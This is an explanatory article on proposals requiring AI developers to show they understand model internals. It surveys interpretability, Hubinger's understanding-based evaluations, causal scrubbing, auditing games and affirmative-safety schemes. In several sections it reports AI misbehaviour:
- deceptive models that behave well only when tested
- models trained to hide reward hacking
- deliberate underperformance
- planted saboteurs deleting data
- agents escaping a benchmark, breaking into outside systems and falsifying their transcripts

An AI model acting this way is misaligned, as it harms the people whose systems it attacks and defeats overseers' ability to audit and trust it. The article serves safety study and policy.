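# Policy proposals requiring AI developers to demonstrate understanding of model internals

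## What it would mean to require understanding of an AI model

An understanding requirement is a rule that lets a developer train or deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) model only if the developer shows how or why the model behaves as it does. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed such rules since 2023, mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The proposals respond to the fact that a company can train a model, test it and sell it to millions of people without being able to explain how it produces its answers. Legislatures have so far preferred other duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

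### How a working model can be opaque to its makers

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and other programmers can read it. Some early AI systems were just as readable. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of WordNet, a 1995 database of English words. WordNet links "car" to "automobile" because somebody entered them as synonyms, and anyone can look up the entry to see why.

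A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has no such entries. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns numbers standing for words into a prediction of the next word. The prediction depends on the network's weights, numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how the weights are set. Researchers cannot tell in advance which values will work, so they start with random ones. The network receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of rounds, the network can produce text that reads like human writing. Further training, such as rewarding answers that people prefer, also adjusts the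 weights.

People choose the data, the objective and the shape of the network. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) put it in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but not the mechanisms that come out of it. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed a plant successfully without knowing how it works.

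Developers face this opacity even though they can print out every weight and record every activation, meaning the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to an output. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals. Quanta Magazine likens the full record to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, yet nobody can use it to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. This is partly because a model spreads what it represents across a great many neurons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An inspector looking for the rule for answering questions about chest pain would find no block of weights that contains it.

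Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals. Its basic methods are reading and changing activations. A researcher might run a model on one prompt, record the activations of a few components, and paste them into the run for a second prompt. If the second answer shifts to match the first, those components probably carry the relevant information. Researchers have used this method to find where a model stores particular facts, though they could sometimes change a fact by editing a different part of the model. In other experiments, they switched off one component and the rest took over its function. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full account of its models' mechanisms, but it has moved towards research with nearer-term safety uses (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

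Some commentators doubt that anyone will ever fully explain how a neural network works. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* describes neural networks as products of human action but not human design, and predicts limits to how fully anyone can explain even a simple one. If that is right, a law requiring complete explanation would effectively ban neural networks.

### Same score, different workings

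Most of what anyone knows about a model comes from behavioural evidence, such as test scores and the results of deliberate attempts to provoke failures. A small, old experiment shows what such evidence can miss. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, the same final training in judging whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on cases like this ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies.

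The better copies used sentence structure, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), while the others used something close to a "bag of words", which ignores word order. The paper also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights. Sorting the copies by their weights therefore gives nearly the same division as sorting them by their scores on the harder test.

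The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the random batching of the training examples, so nobody had chosen one method over the other. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports similar results for every application it covers, with models that tied on standard tests performing differently on stress tests because of choices as arbitrary as a random seed.

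McCoy and colleagues caught the difference with another behavioural test, as a defender of behavioural testing could fairly point out. But they had to suspect the shortcut first and then write sentences that would expose it. Examining the weights alone would not have been enough either, because it would have shown that there were two groups of models but not that one group ignored word order.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two tiny networks that draw the same picture of a skull but differ internally. Each network outputs a colour for every pixel position. Positions are the only inputs, so the researchers could check all of them, and the outputs matched, which means no test of outputs could have distinguished the networks. One network, found by an open-ended evolutionary search, built the skull from orderly, reusable parts,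 while the other, trained conventionally, used redundant, tangled fragments. When the researchers varied the weights, the orderly kind of network allowed far better control over the underlying features of the image. This has some practical relevance because developers keep adjusting commercial models after release, although Kumar and colleagues offer only a hypothesis that large models resemble the tangled network.

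Nobody can check a frontier model's behavior on every input, and ordinary test scores can be badly misleading. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

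A harder problem is a deceptive model, which behaves well when its inputs suggest it is being tested or watched and would behave differently otherwise. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can by itself establish how a model that recognises tests would behave elsewhere. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is still an output rather than a view of the inside. Lindsey classes it with the other black-box evidence and warns that more of a model's reasoning now takes place without appearing in the text.

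### Four things "understanding" can mean

A statute that only told developers to understand their models would leave someone else to decide what counts as understanding. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A requirement to understand a model could mean at least four different things.

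One possible requirement is to explain a single output. Suppose, to use ARI's example, a health chatbot reassures a patient who has just described a serious symptom. An explanation would trace which words in the conversation and which internal steps led to the reassurance. A court or an accident investigator would want this kind of explanation. But it could be correct and still reveal little about how the chatbot would respond to the next patient, which is why Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made a given decision from how it solves a whole class of problems.

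Researchers can try to answer the broader question by locating mechanisms inside a model. In a well-known case, which ARI recounts, Anthropic researchers found an internal feature that became active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, across different phrasings and languages. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic, which showed that the feature influences behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Most features are much messier. Other researchers labelled one "word starts with the letter S" and then found that it frequently stayed inactive on the word "short". A label that usually fits is scientific progress, but the exceptions may be the cases that matter in a safety argument. Finding one mechanism behind a behaviour also does not show that it is the only one. Quanta Magazine reports that models often contain several independent clusters of components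 that do the same job.

A regulator might care more about whether the developer can predict what the model will do in untested situations than about mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly in these terms, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly describes explanations as valuable because they convey understanding that generalises. Outsiders can score predictions. The developer writes down its forecasts, an independent evaluator runs new cases, and the two compare the forecasts with the results. Someone who knew that a copy of BERT ignored word order, for example, could have forecast its failures on sentences with swapped words. But a developer might also forecast well by extrapolating from past test results, without examining the model's internals, so a rule that scored only predictions would not strictly require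 knowledge of them.

The most ambitious demand is a proof that the model can never behave in a certain way, whatever the input. This is usually attempted through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification. Such a proof can rule out a behavior without explaining how the model works. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects theoretical obstacles, including two results by Agarwal. For simple feed-forward networks, deciding whether a non-trivial alignment property holds over all inputs is NP-hard, so every known method becomes impractically slow in the worst cases. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer it in every case. These results still leave room for a proof about one particular model and one narrow property. A proof also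 requires a mathematical statement of the property, which is easy to write for "never outputs a number above 100" and very hard for "never helps anyone build a weapon".

### Where a rule can apply, and in what form

Before training, a developer can show only its plans or what it understands about earlier and smaller models, so a requirement at this stage is effectively a requirement to have a method. Its large advantage is that it applies before the developer has spent the money to build the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that has already spent that much has a strong incentive to argue that its model passes.

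Evaluators can examine a model's weights once training ends. Companies first run new models internally, and these are often more capable than anything the public can use, yet outsiders learn little about them. A law that covers only public release, which many people see as the natural checkpoint, would not apply to this period. Release is especially important for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

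A rule can also require the developer to explain what went wrong after an incident has occurred, though by then the harm may have happened. This requirement is narrower, because the developer usually has to explain only one output or one chain of actions. Companies already do some of this work. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has invested heavily in investigating why its models took unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems.

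Disclosure is the mildest form such a rule can take. ARI wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to design a standard format for companies to report what they understand of their models' internals. A company that understood almost nothing could comply by saying so. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, considers requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. The memo expresses doubt that this would be enough to rank companies' efforts, and calls standard metrics "potentially premature". Both groups also suggest rewards, such as tax credits or a preference for more interpretable systems in government purchasing, in place of penalties.

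A mandatory test goes further by fixing a method and perhaps a pass mark, though a legislature could require the test and still let a company release a model that failed. A permit system would prevent that release, because the developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases the model, and doubt counts against the applicant. A ban until a condition is met stops all developers by default. The condition may concern the state of the science rather than any single product, in which case no company can lift the ban by doing careful work on its own model.

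The stricter the requirement, the more exactly it has to define understanding. Vague wording does limited damage in a disclosure rule, because a poor report has few consequences for the company. An official who refuses a permit for a model worth billions has to say precisely what the application lacked, and may have to defend that answer in court. Comparing the proposals therefore means asking what each requires the developer to show, to whom, and what happens if the developer fails.

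## Testing whether developers understand their models

In March 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed that evaluators grade developers on how well they understand their own models. His blog post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* argued that someone needed to invent a test for this and explained why each candidate he could think of fell short.

### Why behavioural tests suit capability better than alignment

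A capability test measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to another server, while an alignment test measures whether it would try. Hubinger approved of the capability tests in GPT-4's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. He distrusted the same approach for alignment because of how training works.

A model that can write working malware might hide the skill by answering badly. Evaluators can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow task, here malware problems with known solutions. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to correct each bad answer. To keep hiding the skill, the model would have to interfere with its own training, which Hubinger considers quite difficult. The check is weaker if the evaluators have no example solutions and can only reward good attempts, because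 the algorithm has nothing to reward if the model never makes one.

No comparable method exposes a model that only pretends to be aligned. A deceptive model gives the answers its trainers want, so training does not correct it. Evaluators also cannot check their conclusions against what a model would do when nobody is checking. Hubinger worried that regulators might still define safety as passing outside behavioural tests. Companies that passed would then have little reason to work on deception.

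He proposed testing whether developers know "what sort of model they got and why they got it". Finding deception in a finished model requires outwitting a capable adversary that is trying to escape detection. Preventing deception during training may be easier, because the adversary never has to exist. A developer could study checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and use them to argue that deception never developed. A test of the finished model alone would leave out that evidence.

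A developer's account only helps if it is correct. A company with a confident but mistaken theory of its training process could write a persuasive report, so evaluators still need a way to grade it.

Hubinger wanted to keep behavioural tests and use the capability results to decide how well developers must understand a model. Developers would need only a modest explanation of a model too weak to do serious damage, and the requirements would rise as models became more capable. He also thought the public would find this standard reasonable, which would make it easier to adopt than many alternatives.

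### Two conditions for a usable standard

Hubinger's first condition was that the standard should favour no single method. Techniques for understanding models change quickly, and researchers who doubt one technique would resist a rule that required it. He explicitly did not ask for a standard based on interpretability. His proposal is therefore broader than a rule about model internals, since a sound argument about why the training process produces safe models would also count, even if nobody had examined the model's activations.

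The second condition was that the required understanding be deep enough to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger was not sure that anyone had yet understood any model that well, which left evaluators without an example to copy.

It is hard to make a test of understanding both strict and open to different methods. An evaluator can apply a fixed procedure strictly because every developer does the same thing and the results can be compared. If one developer submits an analysis of activations and another submits a theory of training, the evaluator has to judge which is more convincing, and a weak argument is more likely to pass.

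### Causal scrubbing and the explanation that everything matters

Causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research, tests a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. In the simplest version, the tester replaces the activations of the parts that supposedly do not matter with activations the network computed on other inputs chosen at random. If the claim is right, the network still produces the behaviour. Fuller versions also test claims about what information each part carries.

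In a toy example, a model with 100 components answers 98% of questions correctly using only components 4, 17 and 60. A tester checks a researcher's explanation of the model by scrambling every component the researcher doesn't name. A researcher who names all three passes, because accuracy stays at 98% when the other 97 are scrambled. A researcher who names only 4 and 17 fails, because component 60 is also scrambled and accuracy falls to, say, 61%. A researcher who claims that all 100 components matter also passes, because the tester has nothing to scramble, even though the claim doesn't explain how the model works.

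This was Hubinger's main objection. Causal scrubbing shows that the named parts are sufficient for the behaviour but does not show that they are necessary. Redwood replied in the comments that it was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations. It measured size by how many dimensions an explanation used of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a model's layers read and update. In the toy model, a simpler penalty of half a point per named component would give these scores:

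| Components said to matter | Components scrambled | Accuracy afterwards | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 17 and 60 | 97 | 98% | 96.5 |
| 4 and 17 | 98 | 61% | 60 |
| All 100 | 0 | 98% | 48 |

The empty explanation now ranks last. But if another behaviour depended on 80 components, its correct explanation would score only 58, less than the faulty two-component explanation in the table. Someone would have to decide how heavily to penalise size, and examining the model would not show what the penalty should be.

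Redwood's experiments included a second safeguard, which let an adversary restore any parts labeled unimportant in the explanation. The explanation failed if this changed the predictions much. This safeguard catches parts that cancel each other out. If component 30 pushes an answer up and component 31 pushes it down by the same amount, scrambling both might not visibly change the predictions. Restoring component 30 alone would reveal that both had been active.

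Redwood acknowledged that these changes would not address every concern. Causal scrubbing still requires one particular form of explanation, which conflicts with Hubinger's first condition. It also measures average performance over a chosen set of inputs, so the toy model's 98% could hide a rare input on which a different component takes over. Hubinger thought using the full training data would help a lot, though he was not sure it would solve the problem.

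### Games and forecasts

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Hubinger objected that these games test the investigators' tools rather than their knowledge of a particular model. A company might win many games and still misunderstand the model it is about to release. He did think that games could show a tool to be robust, and later proposals for affirmative safety included a related idea, a detection test with 100 models.

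Forecasting looked more directly relevant because the event Hubinger feared most, a model turning against its developers once it can get away with it, is a case of a model behaving differently in a new situation. But a developer can forecast well without knowing a model's internals. In Hubinger's extreme example, the developer trains a second, similar model, watches what it does and reports that as the forecast.

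Even an honest forecaster may be unable to check a prediction about how a model will behave in a critical situation. Safety researchers illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Anyone with a computer can quickly check a proposed pair of factors, but nobody is known to have found the right pair. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw the correct factors, and testers could not stage that situation because they do not have them. A forecaster who correctly predicted the model's ordinary behaviour might still be wrong about what it would do then.

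Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a 2025 project on using very limited test data to forecast whether risks will appear after a model's release. This could help predict rare failures. But if a model fails only when given a signal that testers cannot produce, testing more ordinary prompts would not obviously help.

### Removing data and explaining past failures

Hubinger suggested further tests in the comments. In one, testers find a failure and the developer must fix it only by removing training data. This requires the developer to know which data caused the failure, whereas adding examples of good behaviour can suppress a failure even if nobody knows its cause.

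A commenter pointed out that a developer working near the limit of its budget cannot retrain a model for every failure. Hubinger agreed that the literal test was too expensive and hoped for an approximation. He was also unsure whether passing it would be necessary or sufficient for safety.

Anthropic has since worked on parts of the problem. Its blog lists a 2023 method for finding training examples that contributed to a particular output, and 2025 experiments on removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers chose the topic beforehand, whereas Hubinger's test would require a developer to start from an unexpected failure and trace it to its source.

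Hubinger also considered requiring developers to explain exactly why every past failure occurred. This would suit a world where AI advances slowly enough that early failures are survivable. Explaining every failure would be a high bar, and he hoped that the same knowledge might prevent a catastrophe later.

An incident in July 2026 shows how difficult it can be to test whether developers understand their models. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with a message board. The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts,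 and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers could not either. Henry searched all 142 pages of the two organisations' reports and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". An explanation that depends on what the agents wrote about themselves would be unlikely to meet Hubinger's standard. A rule of this kind would at least have to require developers to preserve the model for investigators.

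Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in earlier system cards, but recognising them had evidently not been enough to prevent them. Anthropic was still analysing the incidents when it published this account, and said that lasting progress also depends on learning how misalignment arises.

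Hubinger's last suggestion, which applied to all the others, was that evaluators should look for guarantees about a model's worst behaviour that hold beyond a narrow set of inputs. A standard that only required developers to understand a model's average behaviour on familiar inputs would have the same weakness as the behavioural tests it was meant to supplement.

### What auditing games have found

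In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model with one planted objective. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately performed below their ability, and black-box access, meaning access to only prompts and outputs, was not enough to identify them.

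Auditing games with human investigators are hard to repeat, because anyone who knows the answer cannot play again. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to investigate instead, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how the company also used them on real models. After enough conversation with a copy of itself, Claude Opus 4 very often began expressing "spiritual bliss". One of the agents found this behaviour, which appears in the Claude 4 system card.

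Sheshadri and colleagues used the same approach for a much larger comparison of tools. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Some copies flattered every user, while others subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the copies not to disclose their behaviour, using a milder and a tougher method.

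An AI agent investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format. These continuations often contained material that the target had learned to withhold as a chatbot.

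Tools that read or changed activations did less well. On the copies that were easiest to audit, five such tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On copies with the tougher training against confession, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. One tool meant to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have and the agent pursued them.

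Two of the cases show why access to internals did not produce answers more reliably. Some copies were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one such copy in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, it succeeded in 8 runs, because the tool highlighted features about AI governance and the agent followed them up. With the best black-box tool, it succeeded in 15. Another copy cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating.

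The failure in the second case was at least partly due to the agent, and a more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence. The planted behaviours may also have been unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Their main results come from a single base model, so the tools could rank differently on other models.

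For a regulator, the choice of planted faults could matter as much as the choice of tools. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of model copies to 22.2% on the hardest. A developer allowed to choose its own test models could make its auditing methods look more than twice as effective.

Another 2026 game tested something closer to Anthropic's real release procedure. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) reports that an automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's actual audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly and put the chance of sabotage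 above 97% for each of the three saboteurs.

The agent's summaries and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating actions by the other two, but left them out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into an overall report. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. A regulator that received only the summary would have missed two models that were openly sabotaging their developer.

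An important limitation of the audit is that the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade one. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit, which used transcripts and no internal evidence, shows that behavioural testing can catch a model that makes no effort to hide, which Hubinger never disputed.

Outside evaluators have the same difficulty with concealment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and watched for sabotage of safety research. The institute found none in three Anthropic models, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

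### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use evidence from model internals when they assess models for release, often to find out whether a model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic studied this question with Claude Sonnet. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, concludes from Anthropic's work that simple steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations, worked better than more complex methods.

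Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 went further by turning activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry useful information about the activation.

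In the Opus 4.6 audit, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Someone who read only its answers and written reasoning could have missed this. The researchers checked the findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A pair of models could in principle develop a private code that reconstructs activations well but misleads human readers, though in the researchers' evaluations the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

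This evidence weakened the case for the model's safety. METR (2026) raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly with the company about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed. It recommended investigating both test awareness and disguised reasoning more deeply.

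Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This result is more favourable to internal evidence than the *AuditBench* comparison published three months earlier. The experiments were different, so they do not settle whether internals or prompts are generally better evidence. But they suggest that a law naming the best technique of early 2026 could have been out of date by the summer, as Hubinger anticipated in his first condition.

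In April 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. According to the company's blog, a single adapter worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its long-term agenda to research it expects to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey listed monitoring for misalignment that models do not express in words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

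Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while the need for partial answers has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

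Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can measure progress. The team found that most existing techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models acting as agents in complex environments, the conditions in which the 2026 incidents occurred.

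Both teams still pursue internal evidence. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which would not require a complete explanation of a model. But a law demanding a full mechanistic account would require something that two of the leading teams no longer treat as their main goal.

### What a developer could show today

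A developer can use internal evidence to show that a model has a particular problem. For example, several methods supported the finding that Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested without saying so. Showing that a model has no such problem is much harder. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment" but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

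How much a clean audit result lowers the chance of a hidden fault depends on how often the audit finds faults that exist. Suppose a regulator puts that chance at 10% before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of faults, the rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, the average for the hardest models there, the chance falls only to about 8%. Both detection rates are optimistic, because the auditing agent had ten guesses and knew that every model had something to find. Applying them to real audits also assumes that real faults are as easy to detect as planted ones.

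A developer could still submit useful evidence of this kind. It could let outsiders plant faults in copies of its model, report how many its auditors found, and then run the same audit on the version it intended to release. It could also disclose what activation monitors detect after release and which failures it cannot explain. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. Developers would therefore need to repeat these tests for each new model, even if the previous one had done well.

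No developer could currently give the worst-case guarantee that Hubinger wanted, or show from a frontier model's internals that it would behave well in untested situations. If a permit depended on either, regulators would have to refuse every frontier model.

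## Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed grading developers on risk, with understanding as one kind of evidence, whereas Hubinger's proposal would have graded them on how well they understand their models. A regulator would list the harms it wanted to prevent and set a maximum probability for each. Any company developing or deploying a highly capable model would have to show that its risks stayed below these limits. A company with weak evidence would fail even if nobody had found anything wrong with its model.

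Understanding still matters a great deal in this scheme because Wasil and colleagues treat a poorly understood part of a system as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Seals in the shuttle's rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion, and the same objection applies to relying on an AI model's clean record.

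### Risk limits without a time period

Wasil and colleagues gave example limits for eight categories of harm. They stressed that these were only illustrations and that other processes should set the actual limits.

| Example limit | Categories of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, other major threats to national security, widespread loss of control over AI |
| 1 in 10,000 | Increased bias and discrimination, misinformation |
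| 1 in 1,000 | Concentration of power, economic shock |

The paper's limits for AI are probabilities with no time period. They could apply to each model over its lifetime, to each developer every year, or to the whole industry. By contrast, a nuclear standard the paper cites requires designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

A risk limit allows much more total risk if it applies to each model rather than to the whole industry. If companies release 50 models a year that each just meet the per-model limit for loss of control, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 40 over half a century. An industry-wide limit would be stricter, but the regulator would have to divide it among competing companies.

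Some of the harms would also need better definitions. The limit on economic shock covers automation that arrives "without adequate societal preparations", and those preparations depend on governments and employers at least as much as on the developer.

It is also unclear how to estimate the probabilities. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too new for good quantitative analysis. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve will fail from records of past failures, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

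### Evidence from outputs, internals and training

Behavioural evidence becomes more convincing as tests become more numerous, more varied and closer to real use. Wasil and colleagues' main example is a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a novice helps to train a model by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the model learned the task or learned to give wrong answers that a novice would accept. OpenAI ran a related experiment in which a model the size of GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for humans supervising a system more capable than themselves. These experiments need an expert who knows the right answer, so they become harder to run as models become more capable than the experts.

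Wasil and colleagues call evidence about a model's internals "cognitive evidence". One test they suggest is a simulatability test, in which developers predict how their model will behave in new situations. They count this as cognitive evidence, but a developer can predict well just by watching a similar model, a weakness Hubinger had already found in forecasting. The paper also doesn't set a pass mark for the test.

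The proposal's most distinctive suggestion is a test of whether developers can detect deception. The testers take an honest model and a deceptive one and choose only inputs on which both produce identical outputs, so the developer has to examine the models' internals to tell them apart. In a larger version, the developer receives 100 models and does not know how many are deceptive. The testers repeat the exercise in different settings and for different dangerous qualities. Such a test would rule out tools that work entirely from outputs, like the one that did best in the *AuditBench* comparison.

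A regulator could also ask for a formal argument about a model's internals. The developer would find a statement that would be evidence of safety if true, then prove it. A computer can check a proof that is too complicated for the developer to follow, which is attractive if models also become too complicated to follow, but someone still has to find the right statement. One useful statement would be "The model reports what it believes", and Wasil and colleagues point to research on drawing out a model's hidden knowledge. They acknowledge that nobody knew how to guarantee honest reports from a powerful model, and that attempts to define a model's "beliefs" mathematically were at an extremely early stage. Most existing proofs concerned much smaller claims, such as that a slight change to an input would not alter the output.

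Their third category, developmental evidence, covers the training process. The paper uses it mainly for systems designed from the start to carry mathematical guarantees, though Hubinger's argument from checkpoints would seem to fit there naturally. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is closer to what Hubinger had in mind. In the proposed training method, two AI systems debate the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a human's judgment of the debate. The sketch sets out how a developer might argue that such training limits the share of misaligned outputs, though the argument often relies on research that nobody has done yet.

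Wasil and colleagues would also let regulators consider how a company is run, including its protection against theft of model weights and its plans for shutting a model down in an emergency.

On cognitive evidence, Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that as of 2024 they knew of no interpretability finding that could meaningfully strengthen an affirmative argument for safety. They present all these kinds of evidence as options for regulators and do not say which combination would be enough. A regulator that adopted the scheme that year would therefore have had to either accept mostly behavioural evidence or approve very little.

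### What 300,000 clean tests would show

The paper does not calculate how much testing its limits would require. Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. A developer that ran 300,000 trials without a failure could therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below the limit. If the model failed once, the developer would need about 474,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

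A large company could run 300,000 automated tests, but the calculation only works if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use. A developer might run 3,000 prompts 100 times each. If the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given prompt, the repeats add little information, and the results support a limit closer to 1 in 1,000. People will also use the model in ways the test writers did not anticipate, and a model that detects the tests may behave differently outside them.

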